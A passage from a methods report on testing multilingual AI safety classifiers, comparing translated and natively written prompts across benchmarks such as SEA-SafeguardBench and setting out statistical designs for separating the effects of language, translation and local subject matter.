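| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Of the 24 systems with published results, 16 had a smaller gap on the native prompts and 8 had a larger one. The average gap was still slightly higher on the native prompts because some of the increases were large. On the translated subset, X-Guard and Llama Guard 3 lose about the same amount outside English, but on the native prompts X-Guard loses almost seven times as much.

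X-Guard's larger gap comes mostly from Tagalog and Thai. On the native prompts, its AUPRC was 33 points lower in Tagalog than in English and 19 points lower in Thai, but only 2 to 4 points lower in Tamil, Malay, Indonesian and Vietnamese. X-Guard translates its input into English, so the cause could be a translation model that is weak in Tagalog and Thai.

The results for LionGuard-2, a small classifier developed for Singapore, show that the gap between English and Burmese scores can widen without the classifier getting worse at Burmese. Its AUPRC in Burmese was 58.3 on the General subset and 49.4 on the native prompts. Harmful prompts make up 58% of the General subset and 50% of the native prompts, so both scores are about what random guessing would produce. The gap grew because the chance level fell and the native writers' English prompts were easier than the General ones.

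### Scores near the ceiling

The clear contrast within each pair makes the In-the-wild prompts easy to classify. Many systems scored above 95 in English, which leaves little room for differences. Llama Guard 3's gap was smaller on the native prompts than on the translations, but its distance from a perfect score grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases:

| Subset | Points below 100 in English | Points below 100 in local languages | Increase |
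|---|---|---|---|
| General | 6.1 | 9.6 | 57% |
| In-the-wild | 2.7 | 4.3 | 59% |

By this measure, Llama Guard 3 handled other languages no better when the prompts were native. The native prompts were just easier in every language. The same calculation confirms that X-Guard did worse. Its distance from a perfect score grew by 21% on the General subset but more than quadrupled on the native prompts.

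A classifier with a high AUPRC can still miss many harmful prompts. On the English prompts about Thailand, Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 93.0, but its F1 and false positive rate imply that it caught only about 32% of the harmful ones, and about 36% in Thai. It ranked harmful prompts above safe ones but gave most of the harmful ones scores below its threshold. Tasawong and colleagues found that its F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1, compared with the usual 0.5.

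The prompts' local references don't seem to have caused much difficulty. Almost half the distinct words in the English In-the-wild prompts, such as "Songkran" and "laksa", don't occur in the General subset, yet most systems scored higher on the In-the-wild prompts. An unfamiliar festival or dish hardly matters if it's clear what the writer of the prompt wants.

The English versions may also make the gap smaller. The same person wrote both versions of a prompt, so they probably share simple phrasing and sentence structure, which would reduce the gap compared with prompts written independently. English written by second-language speakers may also be harder to classify than native speakers' English, which would reduce the gap further. An English speaker from the same country could write or edit the English version to limit both effects.

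### The large fall on local taboos

Average AUPRC is lower on the Content generation prompts than on the General subset, by 36.4 points in English and 36.2 points in the local languages. Language cannot be the main cause, because the drop is almost the same in English. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that classifiers lack knowledge of the region's taboos and sensitivities.

The subset's treatment of disputed prompts is an equally important cause. About 52% of the prompts are labelled sensitive, 25% safe and 22% harmful. Most classifiers can only answer "safe" or "harmful", so the team counted sensitive prompts as safe, reasoning that a chatbot can handle them carefully in its reply. (They counted sensitive replies as harmful.) A classifier therefore loses points for ranking a disputed prompt above a harmful one, even if some of the local annotators considered the disputed prompt harmful.

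Counting sensitive prompts as safe also lowers precision, and therefore AUPRC, because only 22% of the prompts then count as harmful, compared with 58% in the General subset. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 20% of the others would have a precision of 53% when 22% of prompts are harmful and 85% when 58% are.

The appendix to the SEA-SafeguardBench paper gives results for 22 of the systems without the sensitive prompts. Removing these prompts raises the systems' average AUPRC from 51 to 80 in English and from 44 to 71 in the local languages, which is only about 7 and 10 points below the General subset. Most of the 36-point fall therefore comes from including these disputed prompts and counting them as safe. The remaining fall may reflect unfamiliar taboos, but it may also reflect the share of harmful prompts, which at 47% is still lower than in the General subset.

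Removing the sensitive prompts also widens the gap between languages, from about 7 points to 9 according to the appendix. These disputed prompts lower scores in every language and seem to hide part of the gap.

Tasawong and colleagues consider the results without sensitive prompts less significant, because handling such prompts is the main challenge of cultural safety. Leaving them out would make the test less realistic, but a single figure that counts them as safe mixes the classifier's mistakes with the annotators' disagreements. A fairer way to include them is to check whether the classifier gives them scores near the middle of the scale. The three classifiers the team examined did not, and often rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

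There is some direct evidence that local knowledge matters. The team told three general language models to consider the relevant country's norms when classifying the prompts. This instruction raised AUPRC by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the local languages for Gemma-SEA-LION, which had been trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, but lowered it slightly for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. The instruction may help only models that already know the norms.

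Two features of the subset limit what it can show about taboos. The team dropped prompts that a language model refused to answer, which probably removed some of the most obviously harmful ones. The number of harmful prompts also varies greatly between countries. Myanmar has only 8, each in English and Burmese, so relabelling one or two could change its score considerably.

### Global and local harm in the Aya red-teaming set

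The Aya red-teaming set contains 7,419 harmful prompts written by paid native speakers of Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. The writers labeled each prompt global if people anywhere would recognize the harm, or local if the harm depends on a particular culture, history or language. For example, a common English endearment for a baby is very offensive in Persian, so a Persian prompt that uses it counts as local.

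About a third of the prompts are local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers chose their own topics, so the difference may reflect the writers more than the languages. Earlier submissions also often confused global and local harm, according to the guidelines. A second person should check the labels before a tester compares results on the two.

Aakanksha and colleagues used the set to test chatbots, not safety classifiers. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, and native speakers judged a sample in six languages. Before safety training, the chatbot gave harmful replies 30.8% of the time according to GPT-4 and 56.7% of the time according to the native speakers. The two agreed on 66.8% of replies, which the paper describes as high. If all three figures describe the same replies, GPT-4 caught only about half of those that the speakers considered harmful,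 and a classifier that missed that many would be a poor safeguard.

The team also translated the English prompts into the other languages as a control, since the native prompts might vary in severity from one language to another. A gap between a classifier's scores on the native English and Arabic prompts could therefore partly reflect a difference in severity, because the two sets are different texts by different people.

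Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, did test classifiers on the Aya prompts, alongside two translated sets. These are three of the classifiers they compared with their own:

| Classifier | Aya (native) | MultiJail (translated) | XSafety (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.8% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| PolyGuard | 90.3% | 82.0% | 96.4% |
| WildGuard | 61.5% | 42.6% | 71.2% |

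The figures are accuracies averaged over languages. Of the 12 classifiers, 10 did better on Aya than on MultiJail, but 9 did worse on Aya than on XSafety, so Aya's native prompts were not consistently harder. This is weak evidence about the effect of translation, because MultiJail includes languages that many classifiers handle badly, such as Swahili and Javanese, and the three sets contain different kinds of request.

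### Harm that is not the main subject

XL-SafetyBench, published in May 2026, tested 37 chatbots and no classifiers, and its native speakers chose among model-written prompts instead of writing their own. It therefore can't show how well a classifier does on natively written text. The native speakers agreed on 93% to 98% of decisions about whether a candidate prompt was valid, but they agreed only moderately when rating how good the candidates were as test items, with a weighted kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

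In an experiment useful for anyone writing a brief, Choi and colleagues compared short questions that directly involved a local taboo with longer requests in which the same taboo was a minor detail. In one Turkish example, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. Ten leading chatbots detected the problem in 83.2% of the short questions but only 49.9% of the longer requests, and all ten did worse on the longer ones.

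The comparison used prompts in the same language, so it doesn't measure the effect of translation. It may explain why the native prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench were so easy, because a writer who has to produce one safe and one harmful prompt on a topic is likely to make the harm the main point. Testers could ask for some pairs in which the harmful part is a small detail in a longer message and the safe prompt has the same length and tone.

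The benchmark's country results are harder to use because each country has only one language and its own prompts. Attacks succeeded in 57.0% of cases for the United Arab Emirates and 34.5% for the United States, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country. They suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. A classifier test could do the same by having writers in each country produce prompts in Spanish.

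## Designing a comparison that separates language, translation and subject matter

Natively written test sets usually differ from translated ones in topic and difficulty as well as in wording. In SEA-SafeguardBench, the native prompts were easier than the general ones even in English, so comparing scores on the two sets reveals little about translation. A tester can separate the causes of a score difference by translating in both directions, and preparing several versions of the same item gives a finer breakdown.

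### The four-cell design

The tester collects one set of items written in English and another written in the local language, then translates each set into the other language. Each classifier gets four scores:

| | In English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Items written in English | a (original) | b (translated) |
| Items written in the local language | d (translated) | c (original) |

*MultiLoKo* uses the same arrangement for its knowledge questions.

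The simplest analysis is an additive model, in which each departure from original English text costs the classifier a fixed number of points. L is the cost of the local language, T the cost of translation and C the cost of local subject matter. (T is now a cost, and b is the score on translated text.) The model gives

b = a − L − T

c = a − L − C

d = a − T − C

For the items written in English, the gap between the languages is a − b = L + T, because the local-language version is the translated one. For the items written in the local language, the gap is d − c = L − T, because the English version is the translated one. Adding the two gaps cancels T, and subtracting them cancels L:

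L = ((a − b) + (d − c)) / 2

T = ((a − b) − (d − c)) / 2

C = ((a − d) + (b − c)) / 2

A negative T means that the classifier found translated text easier, and a negative C means that it found local subject matter easier.

Suppose a classifier's recall is 88% for a, 80% for b, 74% for c and 84% for d (the numbers are invented). The gaps a − b and d − c are 8 and 10 points, so L = 9, T = −1 and C = 5. The bias of the translated test is the native score minus the translated score, c − b, which equals T − C, or −6 points. The translated test shows a gap of 8 points, but the gap between original English and native text is 14. Subject matter accounts for 5 of the 6 points of difference, so better translation would hardly help, and the tester needs prompts on local topics.

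Some testers subtract one gap from the other. The result, (a − b) − (d − c), equals 2T and does not include the effect of subject matter, so it can have the opposite sign to c − b.

### What the formulas assume

The model estimates four unknowns from four scores, so it always fits perfectly. A tester therefore can't use the fit to check the model's assumptions.

One assumption is that translation causes the same loss in both directions. If the loss is 6 points for translation into the local language and 2 points for translation into English, and the true L is 5, the two gaps are 11 and 3. The formulas then give T = 4, the correct average, but L = 7, which is 2 points too high. This error is likely for poorly supported languages, since software usually translates better into English than into Hausa or Burmese. Native speakers can reduce the problem by checking both sets of translations and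 repairing those that have lost their harmful meaning.

The model also assumes that the effects don't interact. Suppose translation makes no difference, but the classifier loses 4 extra points when local subject matter appears in the local language, perhaps because it recognizes a local insult only by its English name. The second gap grows by 4 points, and the formulas give T = −2. Translated text then seems easier to classify, although the difference comes from the combination of language and topic.

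Two more sets of text would separate these possibilities. Local writers compose prompts in their own language from a description of each English item's topic and harm, without seeing its wording. English writers do the same for the local items. If the classifier scores e on the new local-language text and f on the new English text, translation lowers the score by e − b into the local language and by f − d into English. Using the local language instead of English lowers the score by a − e for English topics and by f − c for local ones. The tester no longer has to assume that these differences are equal.

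C includes every difference between the two original sets apart from language and translation, such as the writers' instructions and the labelling standard. Giving the English and local writers the same brief, and asking both for the same share of harmful items, makes C easier to interpret. Labelling every item by both the English and the local standard shows how much of C comes from the difference in labelling standards.

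Scores near the maximum cause another problem because they leave little room for differences. The tester can repeat the analysis of recall in logits, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the recall. On that scale, a fall from 97% to 94% is as large as a fall from 80% to 66%.

### Estimates from SEA-SafeguardBench

Tasawong and colleagues report average gaps of 5.7 AUPRC points on the general prompts and 6.1 on the native ones. The formulas give L = 5.9 and T = −0.2. The table also includes four individual systems and the estimates of C, calculated from the published scores.

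| System | a − b | d − c | L | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −6.3 |
| X-Guard | 3.3 | 10.9 | 7.1 | −3.8 | −9.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 6.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | −2.2 | −5.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.7 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 0.4 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | −4.9 |

T is positive for the 16 systems with a smaller gap on the native prompts and negative for the other 8. X-Guard has one of the clearest negative values, so it apparently handles translated prompts better. This may be because it was trained on Google's translations, which Upadhayay and Behzadan say passed translationese on to it and limit its understanding of native slang.

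However, X-Guard's T is about −9 in Thai and Tagalog but between about −3 and +1 in Tamil, Malay, Indonesian and Vietnamese. A general preference for translated wording should appear in more languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failures of X-Guard's own translation model, which may explain the Thai and Tagalog results better than such a preference does.

These figures illustrate the method but don't reliably measure the effect of translation, because SEA-SafeguardBench departs from the four-cell design. People edited all the machine translations, so T doesn't measure the effect of raw machine translation. The same people wrote the native prompts and their English versions, so the English versions weren't plain translations. If that English is as natural as original English, the second gap is L and T is the full difference between the gaps instead of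 half, which would make X-Guard's T −7.6.

Ceiling effects also distort the estimates. The very high English scores on the native prompts compress the second gap, which raises T. Some of the 16 positive values may be positive only for this reason. X-Guard's T is negative despite this.

C mostly reflects how easy the native prompts were. It would probably be even more negative if the two sets had equal shares of harmful prompts.

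For X-Guard, the conclusion depends on which English score is used. Its AUPRC was 5.4 points higher on the native prompts than on the translated ones, so the translated test overstates the gap with English if both sets are compared with a single English score. If each set is compared with its own English score, the translated test understates the gap by 7.6 points. The second comparison is more informative here because it removes most of the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

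### Several versions of the same item

The four cells show how much translation costs but not whether errors or wording are responsible. To find out, the tester can prepare several versions of each English item, changing one thing at a time:

| Version | Change from the version above | What the difference in score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | | |
| Corrected translation | A speaker repairs the meaning and leaves awkward wording alone | Translation errors |
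| Naturally worded version | A speaker rewrites the text without changing its references or severity | English-like wording |
| Localized version | A speaker replaces foreign references with local ones of equal severity | Local references |

Ordinary post-editing combines the second and third versions. Tasawong and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to correct the meaning of the translations and to edit every one, because they considered none completely natural. A human translation made from scratch is a useful separate comparison, but it doesn't fit into the sequence because a new translator may change errors, wording and tone all at once. Localization can also change phrasing and references together, as it did in LoDNA.

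The editors shouldn't know which items the classifier missed, or they may work harder on those. Native speakers should label every version, since a local reference can make a prompt more or less harmful. If an item is missing any version, the tester should leave out its other versions too.

*How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026, shows how much matching matters. Its MSafeTemp dataset contains translated and localized versions of harmful prompts from two English sets, HarmBench and WildGuardMix. The table gives the percentage of prompts that seven leading chatbots answered unsafely, averaged over 58 languages for HarmBench and 43 for WildGuardMix.

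| Chatbot | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13.7 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 13.1 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 9.3 |

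Localized prompts significantly lowered the rate of unsafe answers for five of the seven chatbots on HarmBench and six on WildGuardMix. Apertus 8B's rate rose on HarmBench but fell on WildGuardMix, so the effect of localization depends on the prompts as well as the model. The rate also rose on HarmBench, from 21.9% to 27.3%, for a smaller Olmo model that was not one of the seven.

These averages don't seem to cover the same prompts. Only a small minority of the prompts have a localized version, yet the translated figures are almost identical to those for the entire translated set. Prompts that suit a local reference may be easier or harder to refuse than the rest. A closer comparison used only cases that had both versions, in 12 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to 14.0% of the translated prompts and 14.4% of the localized ones, so its apparent improvement on HarmBench disappeared.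 Apertus 8B still did worse on the localized prompts, at 13.9% compared with 11.2%. When only the reference in the prompt changed, the localized figures were 13.3% for Olmo and 13.1% for Apertus.

Similar averages can also hide failures on different items. Fewer than half of the harmful requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both. A classifier could likewise have the same recall on two versions but miss different prompts in each.

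MSafeTemp can't show how a classifier would perform, because the study tested chatbots. A chatbot may give a safe answer only because it knows little about a local group or event. A language model wrote the prompts, and each localized version kept the English version's label even if the local reference made the prompt more or less serious. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Two further models agreed with this judge only moderately (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46), mostly because the judge was stricter.

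### Testing a difference on paired items

When a classifier sees two versions of the same items, the tester should compare its verdicts item by item. Suppose it reads 470 harmful items in raw machine translation and in corrected translation:

| | Corrected version flagged | Corrected version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw version flagged | 350 | 23 |
| Raw version missed | 47 | 50 |

Recall is 79.4% on the raw version and 84.5% on the corrected one. The standard test for paired verdicts is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It uses only the discordant pairs, the 70 items on which the two verdicts differ:

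χ² = (47 − 23)² / (47 + 23) = 8.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and 8.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004. If the tester treated the versions as separate samples, the p-value would be about 0.04. Pairing gives stronger evidence because it removes the variation between easy and hard items.

The tester should run the same test on the harmless items, to see whether the corrected versions also cause more false alarms.

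McNemar's test works for verdicts but not for F1, AUPRC or the effects L, T and C. For these, the tester can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. From each original set, draw as many items as it contains, allowing repeats. Draw harmful and harmless items separately to keep their shares constant.
2. Keep all versions of an item together.
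3. Recalculate the scores and effects.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap on simulated data and found that both came close to their intended error rates. An exact version of McNemar's test missed slightly more real differences. The exact version is still the safer choice when there are few discordant pairs.

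### How many items the test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Card and colleagues warn that when a test has low power, the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated and may have the wrong sign. A tester could therefore conclude that translation raises a score when it actually lowers it.

For paired verdicts, the necessary number of items depends on the difference to detect, δ, and the share of discordant pairs, ψ:

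n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a 5-point difference and 15% discordant pairs, the formula gives about 463 pairs. A slightly more careful version, which calculates the variance for the significance level as if there were no difference, gives 469. The table uses that version and rounds the results.

| Difference to detect | 10% discordant | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
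|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,310 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 780 |
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 190 |

These are numbers of harmful items when measuring recall, and of harmless items when measuring the false positive rate. Card and colleagues suggest using earlier data or a pilot to estimate how often the two results will agree, and calculating power for a range of plausible values.

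Comparing recall on different items takes many more items than comparing it on paired ones. To detect a difference between a recall of 80% on one set and 75% on another, the tester needs about 1,090 harmful items in each set. The four-cell design therefore measures L and T, which rest on paired items, more precisely than C and the bias c − b, which compare different items. In the invented example with recalls of 88%, 80%, 74% and 84%, suppose each original set has 470 harmful items and 15% of the pairs are discordant. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.4 points for L and T, 4.3 for C and 5.4 for c − b.

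### Items that are not independent

Translations of the same prompt aren't independent test items. If the original is easy to classify, most of its translations probably are too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows the effect on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Grouping the versions of each question in the calculation made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which means the 2,500 items were only as informative as about 700 independent ones.

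MSafeTemp has the same structure, so it resamples each original prompt together with all its versions. Gemma 4's answers to the translated HarmBench prompts were unsafe 4.2% of the time, with an interval from 3.3% to 5.2%. The interval is about 2 percentage points wide despite well over 100,000 prompts, because they all come from 200 originals.

Prompts by the same writer can also form a cluster. Kotawala gives a formula for how much clustering raises the necessary number of items:

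design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of items per cluster, and ρ is the within-cluster correlation of the quantity the test measures. If three people write 210 harmful prompts and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 2.4, and the prompts are worth about 88 independent ones. Recruiting more writers would help more than asking the same three for more prompts. In Kotawala's reanalysis of a test with 12,032 questions, one comparison seemed to need only 432 questions, but it needed 13,621 after the calculation allowed for similarities within subjects.

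Testing many classifiers in many languages produces false findings by chance. Testing 24 systems in seven languages involves 168 comparisons, and about eight would be significant at the 5% level even if translation made no difference. Holm's correction limits this risk. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 168, the next with 0.05 / 167 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Kotawala calculates that a similar correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory requires fewer items. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for Holm's correction, clustered errors and power calculations.

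### A reporting template

The report should first describe how the testers made the comparison:

| Topic | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Original items | Source, date, language of composition, writers' instructions, number of writers |
| Translation | System and version in each direction, what editors could change, refusals and items removed |
| Labels | Who set them, which language version they read, how often they agreed, results under English and local standards |
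| Classifier | Version, threshold and how it was chosen, translated training data, any role in selecting items |
| Analysis | Main comparison chosen in advance, formula for the gap, clusters, correction for multiple comparisons |

It should then give the results for every cell in each language, including the number of items. This table continues the invented example:

| Items | Language | Harmful / harmless | Recall | False positive rate |
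|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original (a) | English | 470 / 470 | 88% | 6% |
| English original, translated (b) | Local | 470 / 470 | 80% | 7% |
| Local original (c) | Local | 470 / 470 | 74% | 11% |
| Local original, translated (d) | English | 470 / 470 | 84% | 8% |

Finally, following Miller's advice to publish paired differences with their uncertainty, the report should list the effects and their intervals:

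| Effect on recall | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on English items, a − b | 8 | 4.6 to 11.4 |
| Gap on local items, d − c | 10 | 6.6 to 13.4 |
| Language, L | 9 | 6.6 to 11.4 |
| Translation, T | −1 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Subject matter, C | 5 | 0.7 to 9.3 |
| Bias of the translated test, c − b | −6 | −11.4 to −0.6 |

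## Choosing between classifiers with a translated test

A company that needs a classifier for several languages often has a translated test and little or no natively written text. Whether the translated test is enough depends on whether the company wants to rank the candidate classifiers, estimate how much harmful text a classifier will miss in a language, or find out which harms it misses.

A translated test can rank classifiers correctly even when every score is wrong. If translation errors lower the recall of all candidates by 10 points, their order stays the same, but each appears to miss more harm than it does. A translated test also can't show whether a classifier misses local scams or insults that were absent from the English original.

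### Ranking 24 systems

SEA-SafeguardBench has edited translations and native prompts in the same seven languages, so it can be used to check whether translated and native tests rank classifiers similarly. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For 24 systems ranked by the average AUPRC that Tasawong and colleagues report, the correlation between the translated and native rankings is 0.90. The correlation between the rankings on the English originals and the native prompts is lower, at 0.67, so translating a test is better than relying on English results.

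The 24 systems form 276 pairs, and 33 of those pairs change order between the translations and the native prompts. Nearly all the reversals are between systems with similar scores. Of the 170 pairs more than 5 AUPRC points apart on the translations, only 2 change order, compared with 31 of the 106 closer pairs. A shortlist of the seven best systems on the translations would have included the five best on the native prompts. The table shows some of the largest changes, with GPT-4o for comparison.

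| System | AUPRC on translations | Rank | AUPRC on native prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 1 | 98.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.6 | 2 | 95.3 | joint 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.5 | 7 | 97.0 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.1 | 8 | 89.8 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.6 | 12 | 84.7 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83.2 | 14 | 95.3 | joint 6 |

ShieldGemma 9B scores 12.1 points higher on the native prompts than on the translations. It also scores 11.2 points higher when both sets are in English, so native wording does not explain its rise. The model seems to do better on the local prompts in any language.

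This classifier's high rank would not help a buyer who has to use the default threshold, where it catches only about a third of the harmful native prompts. Among the 22 systems with published F1 scores, it ranks 17th on both the native and translated sets. The two F1 rankings have a correlation of 0.94, so the order of these systems at their default thresholds is also similar on both sets.

Rankings for a single language can be much less reliable. For the same 22 systems, the correlation between the AUPRC rankings is 0.84 in Burmese but only 0.59 in Thai. Llama Guard 4 ranks second on the Thai translations and 20th on the native Thai prompts. Chance accounts for some of this, because each language has only a few hundred prompts and many systems have similar scores. Averaging over seven languages reduces these swings.

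The topic of the prompts can also change how classifiers rank. Rankings on the general translations and on prompts about local taboos have a correlation of 0.66. On the taboo prompts, Qwen3Guard falls from second to 12th, and Gemma 3 27B rises from seventh to first. These prompts are also translations, and Tasawong and colleagues count disputed ones as safe, so the change reflects topics and labels rather than native wording.

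### Estimating how much harm a classifier misses

For someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use, its recall at the default threshold matters more than its rank. Tasawong and colleagues don't report recall, but it follows from F1 and the false positive rate f:

recall = F1 × (1 + k × f) / (2 − F1)

Here k is the number of harmless items per harmful one, and all rates are fractions. On the Thai translations, k is 0.72, and Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.795 and a false positive rate of 0.116, so its recall is 0.71. The table gives the results for all seven languages.

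| Language | Recall on translations | Recall on native prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 57% | 48% |
| Indonesian | 73% | 61% |
| Malay | 70% | 49% |
| Tagalog | 71% | 66% |
| Tamil | 69% | 56% |
| Thai | 71% | 36% |
| Vietnamese | 74% | 65% |

The translations make the classifier look better in every language, by 5 points in Tagalog and about 35 in Thai. A team using them would also wrongly prioritize Burmese over Thai, where the classifier misses the most natively written prompts.

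The content of the Thai prompts explains most of the low recall, since recall on their English versions is even lower, at 32%. The language gap on these prompts is therefore slightly negative, even though the classifier misses almost two thirds of the harmful Thai ones.

A tester can't fix translated scores by adding the same correction to each. Across the 24 systems, AUPRC on the native prompts ranges from 7.5 points below the translated score to 12.1 points above it. A correction measured on one classifier could worsen the estimate for another.

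General knowledge tests show a similar contrast between rankings and scores. *MultiLoKo* compares 11 language models on questions that native speakers wrote about local topics and on questions translated from English. The models ranked the same on both, though a model's score in a single language differed by up to 22 points. Many of these differences cancelled out across languages, and no model's average changed by more than about 3 points.

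The ranking of languages by difficulty was less stable. For individual models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.45 to 0.88. *MultiLoKo* concludes that translated questions may be suitable for comparing models on average but not for estimating performance in one language or deciding which language to improve.

Replacing human translations with machine translations also hardly affected the model ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. Only neighbouring models whose scores did not differ significantly changed places. However, the models' average scores ranged from 2.5% to 34%, so most of them were easier to rank than a shortlist of similar safety classifiers would be.

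### When two tests agree only because some models are stronger

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* ranks 30 language models on several tests and compares each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for an exam written in Chinese. It was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and 0.49 for a human translation of the same test.

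Two translated tests, one of science (0.82) and one of mathematics (0.86), had higher correlations than the native test, so what a test measures may matter more than where it was written. The native test's advantage over translated MMLU is also uncertain, because with only 30 models, the 95% interval around its correlation of 0.68 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

Correlations like these can also be high because strong models tend to do well on every test, even if the tests measure different abilities. *Gold vs. Translation* controls for this when comparing machine translations of MMLU with native tests, using 29 models and seven pairings across five Nordic and Baltic languages.

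It first predicts each model's score on the native test from the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It then adds the translated score to see whether the prediction improves:

native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score

native score = a + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated score

If the second equation predicts native scores no better than the first, the translated test adds no information beyond the model's size and reading ability. The improvement is the increase in R², the share of the variation in native scores that the equation explains.

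The table also gives Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Tau between the translated and native rankings of the 24 safety systems is 0.76.

| Native test | Kendall's tau | Increase in R², in points | Evidence that the translation adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
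| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions from another collection | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

"Robust" means that the improvement was statistically significant, b₃ was clearly above zero when the researchers resampled the models, and the result held after they removed any one of 17 model families. In the marginal cases, the improvement was significant but failed at least one of the other checks. The improvement was not significant for the facts about Sweden.

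The two Danish rankings agree well, but the translated score explains less than 1 point of additional variation. Without the control, someone would see only the ranking agreement and overestimate how much the translated test reveals about knowledge of Denmark.

*Gold vs. Translation* concludes that overlap in content matters most, and the weak result for facts about Sweden fits that conclusion. But the test of those facts was also the only native test without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be partly responsible. DeepL produced all the translations, and the pattern may differ in languages that it translates less well.

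The same method can be applied to safety classifiers, using the English score as a proxy for general strength. In SEA-SafeguardBench, scores on the general English prompts explain 68% of the variation in the 24 systems' native scores. Adding the translated scores raises this to 85%. Without Llama 3.2 3B, which has the lowest score on all three sets, the increase is from 47% to 85%. The translated scores therefore add information, beyond the English scores, about how well a classifier handles these languages.

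This may be a favourable case for translation, because the people who wrote the native prompts worked mostly from Llama Guard 3's list of harms, which includes mostly the same harms as the English sets. Several of the systems also share a base model or developer, so there are fewer than 24 independent results. Nobody has run this test with slang-filled forum posts, where translations may be as uninformative as they were for facts about Sweden.

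### Finding the harms a classifier misses

A translated test has the same mix of cases as its English source, including any gaps. In SEA-SafeguardBench's translated subset, only 2 of the 600 prompt-and-reply pairs in each language combine a safe prompt with a harmful reply. A classifier could fail on every such pair with almost no effect on its score.

Tasawong and colleagues found that, across the benchmark, Llama Guard 3 8B misclassified more than 99% of the pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful reply, often by marking both as safe. Most of these pairs come from the subset about local taboos and count as safe prompts with harmful replies only because of how the team treated "sensitive" labels. Even so, the translated subset has too few such pairs to reveal the problem.

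The native prompts reveal more specific failures. For example, Llama Guard 3 passed a request for a post insisting that a sky-lantern festival does not disturb aircraft, although a Thai annotator considered the request harmful. A tester could translate this English example into Thai or any other language, but someone familiar with the festival had to think of it first.

### Decision rules

| Decision | Text to use |
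|---|---|
| Dropping weak candidates for a group of languages | Translations, if the weak candidates trail by more than about 5 AUPRC points |
| Checking whether an update has made a classifier worse | Translations, unless the update added translated training data |
| Testing a classifier that will read only machine-translated text | Translations from the system it will be used with |
| Choosing between candidates with similar scores | Translations plus a native sample |
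| Choosing a classifier for one language | Translations plus a native sample |
| Comparing a guard that translates its input, or learned from translations, with one that does neither | Translations plus a native sample |
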